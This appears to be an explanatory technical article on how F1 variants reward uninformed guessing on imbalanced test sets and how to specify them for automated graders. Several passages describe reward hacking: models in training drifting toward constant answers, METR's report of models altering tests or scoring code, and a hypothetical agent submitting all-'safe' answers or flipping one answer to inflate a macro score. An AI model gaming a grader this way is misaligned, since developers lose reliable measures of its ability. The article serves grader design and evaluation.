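# How F1 and similar scores can be gamed on imbalanced test sets, and how to specify them for an automated grader

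## What an automated grader computes, and what F1 measures

The F1 score is a number between 0 and 1 that summarises how well a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes, finds the members of one class. Researchers use it mostly when that class is rare, such as fraud among card payments or cancer among screened patients. Accuracy, the share of all items classified correctly, is a poor measure in these cases because a classifier that never reports the rare class is still right nearly every time. F1 came into use partly to address this problem. However, several formulas are called F1, and when one class dominates the test set, some of them give a high score to a classifier that has learned nothing. Anyone who uses a program to pass, rank or train models by "F1" therefore needs to know which formula it computes.

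### Automated graders and where they run

An automated grader is a program that scores a model's predictions on held-out data without human judgement of each case. Held-out data are labelled examples kept from both the model and its builders until scoring. The grader compares each prediction with the stored label, counts the matches and mismatches, and puts the counts into a formula. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a grader more broadly, as any logic that scores some aspect of an agent's performance, including human experts and language models as well as code. A grader that computes F1 is plain code, even when a language model produced the predictions.

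Benchmarks are the most familiar use of automated graders. A developer runs a model on a fixed set of questions and publishes the score, or reruns an in-house set after every software change to check whether anything got worse.

Graders also supply the reward in training. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a service, which the company is now winding down, where the customer writes a grader. The platform samples several responses to each prompt, scores them with the grader, and adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. The general method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) credits it with the recent progress of reasoning models.

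More recently, graders have begun to score AI agents that do research. The AI safety organisation BlueDot reproduced one such task from RE-Bench, a set of AI research problems built by the evaluator METR. The agent must speed up a training script. Its score is the logarithm of the script's running time in seconds, and is valid only if the resulting model's weights stay within a fixed distance of a reference model's weights.

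In all of these settings, people rarely read individual predictions because there are too many. OpenAI's service accepted up to 50,000 training examples, so with several responses to each, one pass over the data could require well over 100,000 grades. Anthropic's developer documentation advises builders to prefer many automatically graded questions to a few graded by hand, even if the individual grades are somewhat worse. This is sound advice for reducing noise, but adding questions doesn't correct a fault in the formula, because the fault affects every run alike.

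Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on a benchmark called CORE-Bench. A researcher then examined the tasks and found several faults, including a grader that rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". With the faults fixed and a less restrictive setup around the model, the score rose to 95%. Faults that inflate a score are harder to catch, because developers tend to be suspicious of a low score but have no reason to look into one that is too high.

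### The confusion matrix and the trouble with accuracy

In this example, two filter models label each of 1,000 test messages "safe" or "unsafe". Of these messages, 900 are safe and 100 are unsafe. Model N always answers "safe". Model D catches 70 of the unsafe messages but also labels 50 safe ones "unsafe". To score either model, the grader first needs a positive class, the class whose detection it measures, which here is "unsafe". Prevalence, written p, is the share of test items in the positive class, here 100 out of 1,000, or 0.1. The grader then sorts the predictions into four groups, whose counts form the confusion matrix.

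| Count | True class | Predicted class | Model N | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives (TP) | unsafe | unsafe | 0 | 70 |
| False negatives (FN) | unsafe | safe | 100 | 30 |
| False positives (FP) | safe | unsafe | 0 | 50 |
| True negatives (TN) | safe | safe | 900 | 850 |

Accuracy is (TP + TN) divided by the number of items. Model D scores 0.92, only slightly more than model N, which ignores its input and scores 0.90. Compared with model N, any other filter gains one correct answer for each unsafe message it catches and loses one for each false alarm. Model D would therefore have scored below model N if it had raised 71 false alarms instead of 50.

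Statisticians call this the accuracy paradox, and it gets worse as the positive class becomes rarer. *Performance metrics in machine learning* (Baygin, Dogan and Tuncer, 2026) gives an example with 100 positives among 10,000 items. A rule that always answers "negative" has an accuracy of 0.990. A screening model that finds 80 of the 100 positives but raises 495 false alarms has an accuracy of 0.949. A grader that ranks by accuracy would choose the rule over the model.

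### Precision, recall and their harmonic mean

Two other ratios, precision and recall, leave out the large number of true negatives. Precision is the share of flagged items that are positive, TP / (TP + FP). Recall is the share of positive items that the model flagged, TP / (TP + FN). Model D has a precision of 70/120, or 0.583, and a recall of 70/100, or 0.70. Model N flagged nothing, so its recall is 0 and its precision is 0/0, which is undefined.

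Binary F1 is the harmonic mean of the two for one named class:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall) = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

For model D this gives 140/220, or 0.636. For model N the second form of the formula gives 0/100, which is 0.

The harmonic mean is useful because it lies closer to the smaller of two unequal numbers, so a model cannot make up for very poor precision with excellent recall, or the other way round. For example, a filter that flags every message has a recall of 1.0 and a precision of only 0.1. The ordinary average of the two is 0.55, not far below model D's average of 0.64, but the harmonic mean is 0.18.

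The measure comes from information retrieval, the study of search systems, where the positive class is the set of documents relevant to a query. It goes back to the chapter *Evaluation* in a textbook by van Rijsbergen (1979). According to *A Review of the F-Measure* (Christen, Hand and Kirielle, 2023), the name dates from a 1992 conference on extracting information from text and seems to be an accident, because someone mistook a different function F in van Rijsbergen's book for the definition of the measure.

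Van Rijsbergen worked with the error, E = 1 − F, which he derived in two ways. In the geometric derivation, E is the number of documents that are relevant or retrieved but not both, divided by the number of relevant documents plus the number of retrieved documents. For model D, 100 messages are relevant, 120 are retrieved, and 80 are one but not the other, so E is 80/220 = 0.364, which equals 1 − 0.636.

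The other derivation starts from the user's preferences. Van Rijsbergen supposed that a user might give up one unit of precision for one more unit of recall, but would refuse to give up another for a second unit of recall. On a plot of precision against recall, the curves joining points that such a user finds equally good bend towards the origin, and the harmonic mean produces curves of that shape.

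Christen and colleagues are not persuaded by this argument for the harmonic mean, because the geometric mean produces curves of the same shape. They call the choice arbitrary. They also point out that precision and recall each estimate a probability, while F1 estimates nothing in particular about the classifier. Their strongest objection is that F1 can apply different trade-offs between precision and recall to two models on the same test set. F1 equals a weighted arithmetic mean of the two, in which recall has the weight precision / (precision + recall). That weight is 0.45 for model D, and it would be higher for a model with more misses and fewer false alarms. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, goes further and calls the measure unsuitable for most of the contexts in which people use it. F1 can still be useful in a grader, but it is a convention, and the reason for using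 it has to come from the task.

### What F1 leaves out, and what F-beta changes

The F1 formula does not include true negatives. Baygin and colleagues hold TP at 90 and FN and FP at 10 each, and increase the number of true negatives from 0 to 10,000. Accuracy rises from 0.818 to 0.998, while F1 stays at 0.900.

Ignoring true negatives makes sense for a search engine. The web holds a practically unlimited number of pages that are irrelevant to a query, and adding another million should not improve anyone's score. For other tasks, the blog post *F-measure versus accuracy* (2007) suggests as a rule of thumb that F1 suits "X versus not-X" problems, where it makes sense to ask someone to find the Xs but not the non-Xs. Finding the names of people and places in a text is such a problem, but sorting items into two classes that both matter is not.

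Many real problems fall between the two. Christen and colleagues observe that healthy patients also matter in cancer screening, because each false alarm sends one of them for further tests. They construct two classifiers for 300 positive and 700 negative cases. The first finds 250 of the positives and raises 100 false alarms, while the second finds 195 and raises only 12. Both have an F1 of 0.769, but a hospital would hardly regard them as interchangeable. Christen and colleagues recommend always reporting precision and recall alongside F1, which a grader that returns a single number does not do.

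Where one kind of error costs more than the other, the general form F-beta lets the designer build this in:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

F-beta with β = 1 is F1. With β = 2, each missed item counts four times as much in the denominator as a false alarm, and with β = 0.5, a quarter as much. Model D, whose recall is higher than its precision, scores 0.673 on F2 and 0.603 on F0.5. In van Rijsbergen's definition, β is the ratio of precision to recall at which a user would trade a small gain in one for an equal loss in the other. F-beta excludes true negatives for any β.

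### One set of predictions, five scores

With "unsafe" as the positive class, the two filters have F1 scores of 0 and 0.636, as one would hope. But if the specification is only "F1", the grader might treat "safe" as the positive class, perhaps because someone coded it as 1 in the data. It might also combine the two classes into one number, using micro, weighted or averaged F1, for example. All the scores below come from the same 1,000 predictions by each filter.

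| Score | Model N | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| F1, "safe" as positive class | 0.947 | 0.955 |
| Micro F1 | 0.900 | 0.920 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.853 | 0.923 |
| Averaged F1 | 0.474 | 0.796 |
| F1, "unsafe" as positive class | 0 | 0.636 |

If the pass mark is 0.85, model N passes under three of the five readings, even though it gives every message the same label. Under the first reading, it scores less than 0.01 below model D. Model D fails under two of the readings, so a developer who switched from weighted F1 to F1 for "unsafe" and kept the old pass mark would reject the only filter that works.

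### Three routes to an unearned score

Metric gaming means raising a score without gaining the ability that the score should measure. Despite the name, it can be unintentional, because someone can submit a model like model N without meaning to exploit the metric.

A misleadingly high score most often comes from a biased model that nobody built to game the metric. Christen and colleagues note that when the classes are very unequal, a training procedure that minimises the overall error rate may misclassify every case of the smaller class. The builder sees a high score, has no reason to doubt it, and releases the model.

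A second possibility is that a model drifts towards gaming the score during training. When the grader supplies the reward, each update favours whatever scored well, including guesses. *Critique to Verify* (2025) describes this in a model trained to judge whether a solution to a mathematics problem is correct and end with "True" or "False". If nine in ten solutions were correct, answering "True" every time would get nine tenths of the reward without any checking. On imbalanced data, the researchers observed reward hacking, meaning that the reward rose but no longer tracked the real aim. Once the researchers sampled correct and incorrect solutions in equal numbers, the problem went away, and reward and F1 rose together.

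How far such drift goes seems to depend on where training starts. In the experiments of *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), some of the model's responses were hacks, wrong answers that the checking program accepted. When the starting share of hacks was 0.5, acceptance rose and correctness fell throughout the recorded run. When it was 0.1, both rose, and the average curve showed no reward hacking. A developer therefore cannot tell from a rising reward curve alone whether correctness is rising or falling.

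Finally, a capable agent that is told to raise a micro F1 and given a copy of the scoring script can work out that 1,000 answers of "safe" score 0.90, and submit them. It may also bypass the formula. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models that changed the tests or the scoring code. A well-chosen F1 removes the reward for constant answers, whether they come from bias, drift or an agent's calculation, but it doesn't protect against an agent with write access to the scoring code.

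## Finding what a model can score without learning anything

The first task in building a grader is to work out what a submission can score without looking at the inputs. Such a submission, called an uninformed baseline, might give one constant answer or guess randomly at a fixed rate. Other scores on the test set mean little until the builder knows the baseline's score. For example, an F1 of 0.8 takes real skill if one item in a hundred is positive, but a program that always answers "yes" gets the same score if two items in three are positive.

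### The F1 of a guesser

Suppose that a share p of n test items is positive, and that a program flags a share q of the items at random. It flags qn items, and on average a share p of those is positive, so TP = pqn. The denominator of F1, 2TP + FP + FN, is the number of flagged items plus the number of positive items, or qn + pn. The expected score is therefore

F1 = 2pq / (p + q)

The formula is exact if the program always flags the same number of items. If the program decides at random whether to flag each item, independently of the others, the number varies a little, and the formula is a close approximation on a large test set.

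A guesser's precision is p however many items it flags, because a random selection contains the same share of positives as the whole set. Its recall is q. Flagging more items therefore raises recall at no cost in precision, and F1 rises all the way to q = 1, where the program flags everything:

best uninformed F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

A model that always answers "yes" gets an F1 of 0.020 when 1% of the items are positive, 0.182 at 10%, 0.667 at 50% and 0.947 at 90%. Guessing gains little when the positive class is rare, which is a good reason to treat the rare class as positive. Balancing the test set does not help, since always answering "yes" then scores two thirds.

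Van de Bijl, Klein and colleagues showed in *The Dutch Draw* (2022) that the same derivation works for F-beta. Flagging everything is again the best way to guess, and it scores (1 + β²)p / (β²p + 1). With 100 unsafe messages among 1,000, the score is 0.122 for F0.5, 0.182 for F1 and 0.357 for F2. A designer who chooses F2 because missed items are harmful also raises the score for flagging everything.

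Trained models do not always beat this baseline. For eight public datasets, van de Bijl and colleagues found best uninformed F1 scores between 0.209, on bank marketing data, and 0.629, on heart disease data. When they trained five standard algorithms with default settings on the heart disease data, two of them, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour classifier, had a lower F-beta than a program that labels every patient ill. Bad luck may explain the result, since the test set held only about 30 patients, and neither algorithm was trained to maximize F-beta. But a developer who looked only at the raw scores would have had no reason to compare them with the baseline.

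Some researchers prefer a baseline that is easier to beat. *MoVa* (2025), a paper on classifying texts by moral values, compares its models with a guesser whose flag rate q equals the share of positives p, which reduces the formula to F1 = p. In the task of detecting the value of liberty, p is 0.1923, so the baseline is 0.192. A program that always answered "yes" would score 0.323, so a model with an F1 of 0.30 would beat the baseline but still do worse than that program. *MoVa* calls its choice fair because the guesser flags no more often than it should. But a grader's baseline should mark the highest score that requires no knowledge, since a submission can flag as many items as it likes.

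*The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* (2023) shows that, for two classes, no method that ignores the inputs beats the best fixed flagging rate on average over the possible orders of the items. This holds for scores that do not depend on the order of the items, which include all those discussed here. A program can still beat that rate on a particular order. For example, if the test file lists all the positive items first, the program can use an item's position in place of its content, so the builder should shuffle the file.

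### What guessing earns under each formula

The other formulas reward different guesses. The table gives the expected scores of four uninformed baselines at three prevalences. Micro F1 equals accuracy when every item has exactly one label, so the table has no separate column for it.

| Share positive | Baseline | Accuracy | F1, positive class | F1, negative class | Averaged F1 | Weighted F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
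| 0.01 | All positive | 0.010 | 0.020 | 0 | 0.010 | 0.000 |
| 0.01 | All negative | 0.990 | 0 | 0.995 | 0.497 | 0.985 |
| 0.01 | Coin flip | 0.500 | 0.020 | 0.664 | 0.342 | 0.658 |
| 0.01 | Class shares | 0.980 | 0.010 | 0.990 | 0.500 | 0.980 |
| 0.1 | All positive | 0.100 | 0.182 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.018 |
| 0.1 | All negative | 0.900 | 0 | 0.947 | 0.474 | 0.853 |
| 0.1 | Coin flip | 0.500 | 0.167 | 0.643 | 0.405 | 0.595 |
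| 0.1 | Class shares | 0.820 | 0.100 | 0.900 | 0.500 | 0.820 |
| 0.5 | All positive | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | All negative | 0.500 | 0 | 0.667 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 0.5 | Coin flip or class shares | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |

Model N, the filter that always answers "safe", is the "all negative" row at a prevalence of 0.1. It scores highest among the guessers on accuracy, weighted F1 and F1 for "safe". On averaged F1, a program that says "unsafe" to a random tenth of the messages does slightly better, with 0.500 against 0.474. When the fraction it flags equals the prevalence p, its F1 scores for "unsafe" and "safe" are p and 1 − p, so their mean is always 0.5.

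Opitz (2024) proves in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics* that a guesser can score at most 1/n on averaged F1 with n classes, and that it reaches this limit only by guessing each class as often as it occurs in the test set. Accuracy and weighted F1 have no such limit, because always answering with the most common class approaches a perfect score on both as that class's share of the test set approaches 100%.

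The formulas also differ in how much a guesser has to know. To maximize F1 for a named class (binary F1), it only needs to assign every example to that class. To maximize accuracy, it has to know which class is larger, as *The Optimal Input-Independent Baseline for Binary Classification* points out. To maximize averaged F1, it has to know the class shares. Keeping those shares secret therefore gives averaged F1 a little protection but doesn't protect binary F1, and participants can often estimate the shares from the training data.

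### The threshold that maximises F1

Most classifiers give each item a probability of being positive, and a threshold turns the probability into a label. The probabilities are calibrated if they match the actual frequencies, so that about 30% of the items with a probability of 0.3 are positive. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy, 2014) shows that, with calibrated probabilities, the threshold that gives the highest expected F1 is half the best F1 the model can attain.

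This follows from the formula F1 = 2TP / (flagged items + positive items). Flagging one more item that has probability s of being positive adds 2s to the numerator on average and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2s is greater than its current value F, so the item is worth flagging only if s is greater than F/2.

For example, suppose a filter gives 100 of the 1,000 test messages a probability of 0.70 of being unsafe, another 100 a probability of 0.20, and the other 800 a probability of 0.0125. Flagging the first group catches 70 unsafe messages, for an F1 of 140/200, or 0.70. The threshold is half of that, 0.35, so the second group should pass as safe. Flagging it as well would lower F1 to 180/300, or 0.60.

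Suppose a weaker filter gives 100 messages a probability of 0.30 of being unsafe, another 200 a probability of 0.20, and the other 700 about 0.043. Flagging only the first group produces an F1 of 60/200, or 0.30. The second group's probability of 0.20 is more than half of that F1, so flagging it too raises F1, to 140/400, or 0.35. A message with a 20% chance of being unsafe therefore passes under the better filter but is flagged under the weaker one, even though both sets of decisions maximize F1 given each filter's probabilities.

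A filter with no information gives every message a probability of 0.1. Its expected F1 is 0.100 if it flags 100 messages, 0.167 if it flags 500 and 0.182 if it flags all 1,000. The threshold that maximizes F1 is half the maximum F1, or 0.091 here, so every message clears it. The same holds at any prevalence p, because the maximum F1 is 2p / (1 + p), and half of that is p / (1 + p), which is always less than p. If the only goal is a high F1, a model should flag more items the less it can tell the two classes apart. In most applications, a developer would want such a model to flag fewer.

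Lipton and colleagues ran into this when they trained a model to tag biomedical articles with 26,853 subject terms. They set a threshold for each term to maximise the mean F1 over all terms. The model then assigned several very rare terms, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. Compressing the data had probably removed the few words that could have identified articles on these terms. The best F1 the model could reach for "Platypus" was 0.00047, which put the threshold at 0.00023, and many articles scored above that. Nobody would deploy a classifier with such a score for a single term, but the absurd tags were easy to overlook in an average over thousands of terms.

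Flagging everything gives an uninformed model its best F1 on average, but a developer who tunes the threshold on sample data may choose a different one. If the highest-scoring item is positive, flagging that item alone can beat flagging everything on the sample. According to Lipton and colleagues, this can happen in samples of up to about 9,900 items when 1% are positive. In their simulations of uninformed models, the chosen threshold flagged almost everything at high prevalence and almost nothing at low prevalence. An uninformed model tuned for F1 may therefore flag very few items, and the F1 measured on the tuning data will overstate its performance.

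### A paraphrase test where "yes" scores 0.80

The Microsoft Research Paraphrase Corpus (MRPC) tests whether a program can tell that two news sentences mean the same thing. Its test set has 1,147 pairs that are paraphrases and 578 that are not, according to *ABCNN* (2015), so 66.5% of the pairs are positive. Answering "yes" for every pair gives an F1 of 2,294/2,872, or 0.799.

Researchers knew this by 2009, when *A Survey of Paraphrasing and Textual Entailment Methods* included the constant answer in its table of published results. The best systems in the table had an F1 of 0.829, only 0.03 above the constant answer. *Convolutional Neural Network Architectures for Matching Natural Language Sentences* (2015) listed two neural models with F1 scores of 0.795 and 0.797, just below the constant answer. Both had an accuracy of 0.684, against 0.665 for the constant answer, so they had apparently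 learned something that their F1 scores did not reflect.

MRPC later became part of GLUE, a widely used set of language tests. *GLUE* (2018) reports both F1 and accuracy on MRPC because the classes are imbalanced. But the usual advice to use F1 on imbalanced data assumes that the positive class is the rare one. In MRPC the positive class is the larger one, so a model that always guesses positive scores higher on F1 than on accuracy. In GLUE's test on duplicate questions from the website Quora, 63% of the pairs are negative, so the best F1 a model can get without learning anything is only 0.54. *GLUE* notes that the class shares in the Quora test set differ from those in the training set, so a builder has to calculate the baseline from the test labels.

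### High F1 scores on clinical notes

A recent medical study shows that a ranking by F1 can go badly wrong near the baseline, even when the classes are almost equal in size. In *Toward Better Assessment of LLMs' Performance in Clinical Error Detection*, Zhang and Beheshti (2026) tested 15 language models on four sets of clinical notes, two in English, one in Chinese and one in Japanese. The notes come in pairs that differ by a single sentence. One note is correct, and the other contains a deliberately inserted error, such as a wrong diagnosis. The model classifies one note at a time as correct or containing an error.

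Zhang and Beheshti ran each model on each dataset four times, using two prompts and two ways of generating the answer. Averaging the four runs gave 60 average scores, one for each combination of model and dataset. Besides F1, they calculated a "Both-Correct Rate", the share of pairs in which the model flags the faulty note and clears the correct one. Tossing a fair coin for each note would give 25%. Always answering "error" gives 0%, although its F1 on a balanced set is 0.667.

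Thirteen of the 15 models had an average Both-Correct Rate below 25% over the four sets. In 32 of the 60 results, the rate was below 25% even though F1 was at least 0.6. On MS-Test, one of the English sets, the three models with the highest F1 (Gemma 3-4B, Llama 3.2-3B and Mistral 7B) had the three lowest Both-Correct Rates, between 4.5% and 5.9%. They flagged 94 or 95% of all notes. Flagging notes at random at the same rates would get both notes right in about 5 or 6% of pairs, so there is little sign that these models could tell a faulty note from a correct one.

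Calculating the uninformed baseline would have revealed this. MS-Test has 311 notes with an error and 286 without, so always answering "error" gets an F1 of 622/908, or 0.685. The table compares this baseline on each set with the highest average F1 of any model, calculated from the published results of individual runs. The last column shows how many of the top three models by F1 were also in the top three by Both-Correct Rate.

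| Test set | Always "error" | Highest average F1 | Shared top-three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS-Test (English) | 0.685 | 0.681 | 0 |
| MedErrBench (English) | 0.667 | 0.718 | 2 |
| MedErrBench (Chinese) | 0.667 | 0.651 | 0 |
| MedRECT (Japanese) | 0.784 | 0.769 | 0 |

On three of the sets, no model's average reached the score of the constant answer, and the F1 ranking on those sets mostly reflected how often each model output "error". The two rankings agreed only on the set where the best models clearly beat the constant answer. Four sets are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern is what one would expect. Zhang and Beheshti note that F1 can't mislead much once models are right about 90% of the time on both classes.

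A model that scores below the baseline may still have learned something. Zhang and Beheshti also ran a commercial model, GPT-5 mini, on MS-Test. Its F1 was 0.66, lower than that of the three models above and the constant answer, yet it got both notes right in 42.3% of pairs, far more often than any other model. It had evidently learned to recognise many of the errors but did not flag enough notes to maximise F1. The 15 other models were all open-weight, had at most 70 billion parameters, and were given no examples of the task, so their low rates are weak evidence of what stronger systems can do.

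### Rescaling a score against the baseline

Once the builder knows the best uninformed score, a simple formula moves it to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1:

rescaled score = (score − best uninformed score) / (1 − best uninformed score)

It has to be the best uninformed score, or a guesser could still end up above 0. Applied to model D, the working filter, the formula gives these results:

| Score | Best uninformed score | Model D | Model D, rescaled |
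|---|---|---|---|
| F1, "safe" as positive class | 0.947 | 0.955 | 0.146 |
| Micro F1 | 0.900 | 0.920 | 0.200 |
| Weighted F1 | 0.853 | 0.923 | 0.479 |
| Averaged F1 | 0.500 | 0.796 | 0.591 |
| F1, "unsafe" as positive class | 0.182 | 0.636 | 0.556 |

The score of 0.955 covers only about 15% of the distance between guessing and a perfect score. The rescaled micro F1 is the share of errors the model removes compared with always answering "safe". Always answering "safe" makes 100 errors and model D makes 80, so model D removes 20% of them. Model N gets 0 in the first three rows, and −0.05 and −0.22 in the last two, because guessing can do better than model N on those two scores.

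Cvengros and Kortemeyer (2025), in *Assisting the Grading of a Handwritten General Chemistry Exam with Artificial Intelligence*, used a rescaled score of this kind. They compared the points that a language model and human graders gave to exam answers at ETH Zurich, treating each possible number of points as a class. Because averaged F1 tends to fall as the number of classes, n, grows, they reported a "normed F1", (F1 − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n). They describe a score of 0 as random guessing, but it is the best score that guessing can achieve. A constant answer, or guesses spread evenly over unequal classes, would score below 0.

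Cvengros and Kortemeyer also repeat a common rule of thumb that F1 scores above 0.8 are strong, those from 0.6 to 0.8 are acceptable, and those below 0.5 may be unreliable, though they caution that interpretation depends on the situation. These bands can mislead in both directions when applied to raw scores. Always answering "yes" on MRPC earns an acceptable score, just short of strong. The screening model of Baygin and colleagues has an F1 of only 0.237, but with 1% of the items positive, the best uninformed score is 0.020. The model is therefore far better than guessing, and whether it is good enough depends on how much harm its false alarms do.

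Rescaling hides the raw score, so readers can no longer compare the result with published F1 scores or work out the number of errors from it and the class sizes. A rescaled value can also look more informative than it is. When the baseline is 0.947, the formula multiplies every difference by 19, including differences due to chance. One more false alarm from model D would lower its rescaled F1 for "safe" by 0.011, but its rescaled F1 for "unsafe" by less than 0.004.

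Rescaling also doesn't fix a badly chosen formula. It is a linear transformation, so it doesn't change how the formula ranks models on a single test set. Lipton and colleagues similarly note that a trivial score of 0.9 need not be a problem for a single label, because people can adjust their idea of a good score. Model D's five rescaled scores still range from 0.146 to 0.591, so the formulas measure different things even after rescaling gives them a common zero point.

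Rescaling is most useful for setting a pass mark and for averaging over several tasks. Without it, a program that always answers "yes" averages an F1 of 0.565 over two tasks with prevalences of 0.1 and 0.9, mostly from the second task. A pass mark halfway between the always-"yes" score and a perfect score is a raw F1 of 0.591 for "unsafe", but 0.974 for "safe". A grader can print the raw score and the baseline next to the rescaled value so that rescaling doesn't hide them. If there is room for only two numbers, the raw score and the baseline are the better pair, since anyone can calculate the rescaled value from them.

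## Choosing how to average over classes

Rescaling gives the F1 formulas a common zero point, but a builder still has to choose one of them. Binary F1 is enough if the task is to find the members of a single class. A grader that reports one number for several classes has to combine results across them, and at least five formulas for doing this are called F1.

### Five formulas for the same predictions

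All five formulas start from the same counts. The grader treats each class in turn as positive and the rest as negative, and counts TP, FP and FN for each. Model D, the working filter, has a precision of 0.583 and a recall of 0.700 on "unsafe", and 0.966 and 0.944 on "safe". Model N, which always answers "safe", has a precision of 0.900 and a recall of 1 on "safe", and 0 for both on "unsafe" if its undefined precision counts as 0.

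| Score | Formula | Model N | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro F1 | 2ΣTP / (2ΣTP + ΣFP + ΣFN), summed over classes | 0.900 | 0.920 |
| Averaged F1 | Sum of the class F1 scores / number of classes | 0.474 | 0.796 |
| F1 of averages | 2 × mean precision × mean recall / (mean precision + mean recall) | 0.474 | 0.798 |
| Weighted F1 | Sum of (class share × class F1) | 0.853 | 0.923 |
| Per-sample F1 | Mean over items of 2 × shared labels / (true labels + predicted labels) | 0.900 | 0.920 |

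Micro averaging gives every observation the same weight, while macro averaging gives every class the same weight, according to tidymodels, a project that maintains packages for the statistics language R.

Per-sample F1 is meant for items with several labels. Suppose a message is both a threat and spam, and a filter labels it only "threat". There are two true labels and one predicted label, with one match, so the F1 for this message is 2 × 1 / (2 + 1) = 2/3. The grader averages these values over all messages. If every message has exactly one true label and one predicted label, each value is 1 or 0, and the mean is the accuracy.

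### Micro F1 is usually accuracy

Micro F1 also equals accuracy when every item has exactly one true and one predicted label and the grader counts all classes. The proof takes two lines:

- Each correct answer adds one TP, and each wrong answer adds one FP, for the predicted class, and one FN, for the true class.
- With C correct and W wrong answers, micro F1 = 2C / (2C + W + W) = C / (C + W), which is accuracy.

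Replacing accuracy with micro F1 because the classes are imbalanced therefore leaves the score unchanged. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives an example in which a model correctly classifies 80 of 100 items from three classes. Its micro F1 is 80.0%, although it recognises only half the items in one class. Its averaged F1 is slightly lower, at 75.7%.

Micro F1 no longer equals accuracy if the grader leaves out a class. Researchers do this in relation extraction, the task of working out how two people, places or organisations in a sentence are connected. TACRED, a standard dataset for the task, has 106,264 examples, and *Probing Linguistic Features of Sentence-Level Representations in Neural Relation Extraction* (2020) reports that 79.5% are labelled "no_relation". A program that always answered "no_relation" would have a micro F1 of about 0.80 if the grader counted that class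 and 0 if the grader left it out.

Guessing a relation does not help much either. The most common relation in the class counts of *Beyond the Numbers* (2024) is a person's job title, with 3,862 examples. A program that always gave this answer would have a micro F1 of 0.060 over the whole dataset. Trained models score far above that baseline on this version of micro F1, reaching about 0.75 according to *Noise in Relation Classification Dataset TACRED* (2023).

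Suppose 800 of 1,000 sentences contain no relation. A model names 100 of the 200 relations correctly, gives the wrong relation for 40 and misses 60. It also reports a relation in 50 of the 800 other sentences. Its accuracy is 0.850. If the "none" class is left out of the average, TP is 100, FP is 90 and FN is 100, so micro F1 is 200/390, or 0.513. The 750 correct answers of "none" no longer count. A missed relation now adds only a false negative, and an invented one adds only a false positive. Confusing two relations still adds both, so it adds twice as much to the denominator. With only two classes, "safe" and "unsafe", leaving out "safe" gives the binary F1 for "unsafe".

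Leaving a class's items out of the test set, rather than only leaving the class out of the average, hides false alarms on those items. *Morphology-Aware Ambiguity Learning for Wafer Defect Decision Support* (2026), a paper on sorting silicon wafers by type of defect, reports an F1 averaged over eight defect classes and computed only on wafers that have a defect. Missing a defect lowers this score, but reporting a defect on a wafer that has none does not, because that wafer is not in the subset. The paper also reports an averaged F1 for all nine classes on the full test set, where these false alarms count. If a grader scored only the 100 unsafe messages in the running example, a filter that always answered "unsafe" would get a perfect F1.

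### Two formulas called macro F1

"Macro F1" can mean either the mean of the per-class F1 scores or the harmonic mean of mean precision and mean recall. Heidelberg University's *Macro F1 and macro F1* describes how researchers there noticed this while reading a paper that listed F1 scores for 18 classes. The paper had used the second formula, and its macro F1 was well above the mean of the 18 scores. Opitz and Burst (2019), in *Macro F1 and Macro F1*, then worked out how much the results of the two formulas can differ.

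Opitz and Burst proved that F1 of averages is never lower than averaged F1. This holds because the harmonic mean is concave, so applying it to averages gives at least as much as averaging its values. They also proved that the gap can get arbitrarily close to 0.5 when the number of classes is even. With three classes, the limit is 0.444.

For example, suppose a model answers "safe" for one safe message in the running test set and "unsafe" for every other message. It is wrong on 899 of the 1,000 messages.

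| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unsafe" | 100/999 = 0.100 | 100/100 = 1.000 | 0.182 |
| "Safe" | 1/1 = 1.000 | 1/900 = 0.001 | 0.002 |
| Mean | 0.550 | 0.501 | 0.092 |

Averaged F1 is 0.092. F1 of averages is 0.524, the harmonic mean of 0.550 and 0.501. This is higher than model N's 0.474, even though model N is right 90% of the time.

The two formulas differ because F1 of averages multiplies the precision of each class by the recall of every class. Here the perfect precision on "safe" combines with the perfect recall on "unsafe", although neither class has both. In general, the gap is large when some classes have high precision and low recall while others have the reverse, which happens when a model uses some labels far too often and others far too rarely. If precision equals recall in every class, the two formulas agree.

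An agent could exploit this by changing a single answer. A filter that always answers "unsafe" scores 0.091 on both formulas. Correctly changing one answer to "safe" raises its F1 of averages to 0.524 but adds only 0.001 to its averaged F1. The agent can score higher by starting from model N, which always answers "safe", and changing its answer to "unsafe" for one obviously unsafe message. This raises F1 of averages from 0.474 to 0.660, but averaged F1 only to 0.484.

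For ordinary models the difference is small. Model D's two scores differ by 0.002, and when Opitz and Burst simulated classifiers of varying skill on imbalanced data, the gap was at most about 0.02. The gap was much larger for models that only guessed. On 1,000 random datasets with a 95:5 split between two classes, the typical (root mean square) gap for coin-flipping was 0.13, and the two formulas often ranked the guessing models differently.

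The ranking can also change on a balanced test set. An example from Heidelberg University has 10,000 items in each of three classes and two classifiers that are both right 40% of the time. The first assigns half of all items to the middle class, and the second assigns 80%. The second, more biased classifier has a lower averaged F1 (0.362 versus 0.400) but a higher F1 of averages (0.465 versus 0.411).

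Something similar happened in a 2017 contest on classifying tweets as positive, negative or neutral, for which Opitz recalculated the scores. One of the joint winners had an averaged F1 of 65.4 and an F1 of averages of 66.8, while the system in fifth place had 66.0 and 66.1. The winner was therefore behind on the first macro F1 and ahead on the second. The organisers ranked the systems by mean recall, so neither macro F1 affected the official ranking.

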